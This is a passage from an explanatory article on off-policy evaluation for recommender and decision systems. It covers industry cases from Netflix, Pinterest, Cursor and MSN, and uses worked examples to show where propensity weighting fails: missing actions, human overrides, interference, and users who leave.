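The weights nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the old model's favourites, which is good field evidence that weighting can counteract a recommender's tendency to repeat its own past choices. The benefit to users is less clear. Chen and colleagues took the increase in videos viewed as a sign of enjoyment, but viewing time didn't change significantly, so people may just have watched less of each video. The test group was small, and nearly all the training data still came from the old model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a weighted model learns from its own recommendations over several rounds.

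### Systems from 2026

Netflix chooses the artwork shown with each title for a small share of its traffic using a rule whose probabilities it sets, so it can log exact propensities for those choices. In *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) write that, in their experience, this is the most important factor in getting offline results to match live ones.

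Netflix tested three new models. The one with the best weighted estimates overall was also the only one with a significant live gain, of 0.127% on Netflix's main measure of how members discover titles. Another model had estimated gains of 2.2% and 1.7% for two kinds of artwork but no significant live gain. This is encouraging evidence, though from only three models, that the estimates can identify the best model, but they don't predict the size of its gain.

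When the best candidates perform similarly, the estimates may not identify the best one. *Beyond IPS* (2026) compared six rules for choosing content on an industrial platform, using logs without propensities. The estimated gap between the best two was 0.15%, and their order reversed in 24 of 50 random subsamples. The paper recommends a live test in such cases.

Pinterest uses a model to decide when to trigger shopping content, and trained it on data from a 50/50 holdout, so the propensity was known. According to *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026), the system drops records with extreme weights from part of its training. Even so, the share of occasions on which it triggered shopping content fell slowly from month to month. The paper found no harm to engagement and left the analysis of possible feedback loops to future work.

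A company can also avoid most of the need for weights by retraining so often that its data come from the current model. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, can retrain and release its Composer model in about five hours, and it reports 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, its code-completion model. A new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If usage was otherwise unchanged, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, so the gain was mostly fewer unwanted ones. But even fresh data can't show whether users would have accepted a suggestion that Tab no longer makes.

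### What the weights cannot repair

If the old system never took an action in some kind of case, the records contain no outcome to weight. Microsoft's cloud service initially avoided this problem because it waited ten minutes before giving up on an unresponsive machine, so its records also showed what would have happened after any shorter wait. Agarwal and colleagues used these records to estimate that a better rule could cut wasted time by 19%. But once the new rule gives up on some machines immediately, nobody can see whether they would have recovered. To keep collecting this information, a similar method for computer systems, described in *Sayer* (2021), continues to explore the "maximal action", which here would be the longest wait.

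Human overrides can bias off-policy estimates when the reasons for them aren't in the data. Suppose a model randomly recommends that half of 1,000 pumps wait for service, but the crew services every pump that sounds bad. Without service, half of the 100 noisy pumps and 2% of the 900 quiet ones would fail. The log then contains 450 pumps that waited, all quiet, and nine of them fail. Correcting with the model's propensity of 0.5 gives an estimated failure rate without service of 1.8%, when the true rate is 6.8%.

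The 1.8% is, however, a correct estimate of the share of pumps that would fail if the model always recommended waiting and the crew kept overruling it. It is therefore best to log both the recommendation and the final action, and to attach the propensity only to the recommendation.

A new recommender that shows many items per page will rarely produce a page that is already in the log, because there are about nine billion ways to fill even five positions from 100 items. Researchers work around this by making assumptions about users. Jeunen and Gupta weight each position separately, which assumes that the response to one item doesn't depend on the others. Chen and colleagues assume that a user interacts with at most one video per page. Both assumptions are doubtful if a page shows two similar videos that compete for the same click.

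Users may never look at the lower positions in a ranking, so Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, add a second propensity, the probability that the outcome was observed. If the old recommender never varied its rankings, the usual weights fail altogether. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the randomness of clicks instead, but its accuracy depends on how well engineers estimate the click probabilities.

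Late outcomes can bias the data towards actions that get a quick response. If the model trains on clicks as they arrive, an article that people click on immediately will look better than one they click on after a few minutes. MSN's system therefore waited ten minutes after every decision and recorded "no click" if there had been none by then.

Waiting reduces performance when conditions change quickly. A rule trained on one day of MSN data achieved only 73% of the click rate of a freshly trained rule on the second day and 46% on the third.

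Interference can spoil a holdout on a shared system, and it also spoils weighted estimates, because the logged outcomes would change under the new rule. In the earlier two-road example, suppose an app sends each of the 1,000 drivers to B with a probability of 10%, and 100 of them go there. Their trips take 16 minutes, so the weighted estimate for sending everyone to B is also 16 minutes, although the true figure is 25. The propensities are correct, but the estimate describes what happens when one driver changes route and the others don't.

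Bottou and colleagues faced the same problem with advertisers, who change their bids when the auction changes. Their proposed method assumes that advertisers know the average results of their bids and choose the most profitable ones. This assumption makes it possible to estimate the effect of very small changes to the auction's settings after advertisers have adjusted, but not the effect of a completely new auction.

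A model can also change who is in the data. Suppose a music service starts with 500 jazz fans and 500 pop fans, recommends mostly pop, and loses 400 of the jazz fans. It still recommends some jazz at random and logs the probability of each recommendation. If 80% of jazz fans and 20% of pop fans like a jazz recommendation, the weighted estimate is that 30% of users would like one. This is correct for the 600 people who remain, but the figure for the original 1,000 was 50%. The weights correct for how the service chose songs for the remaining users, but not for the loss of the others, who are no longer in the data.

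If the service still has its old membership records, it can weight each remaining jazz fan by a further factor of five to restore the original balance. This works only if the fans who stayed have the same tastes as those who left. The reweighting also can't show whether any of those who left would come back.

The same problem arises within a single session, because each recommendation affects what the user wants next. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) address it in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* by multiplying the weights of successive recommendations. The product quickly becomes extreme (ten weights of 2 multiply to 1,024), so they limited how many weights they multiplied during training. On a large music dataset, their method had higher estimated rewards than standard training, but they estimated the propensities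 and did not test the method on live users. The method also covers only changes during a session, and a listener who stops using the service has no further sessions to weight.
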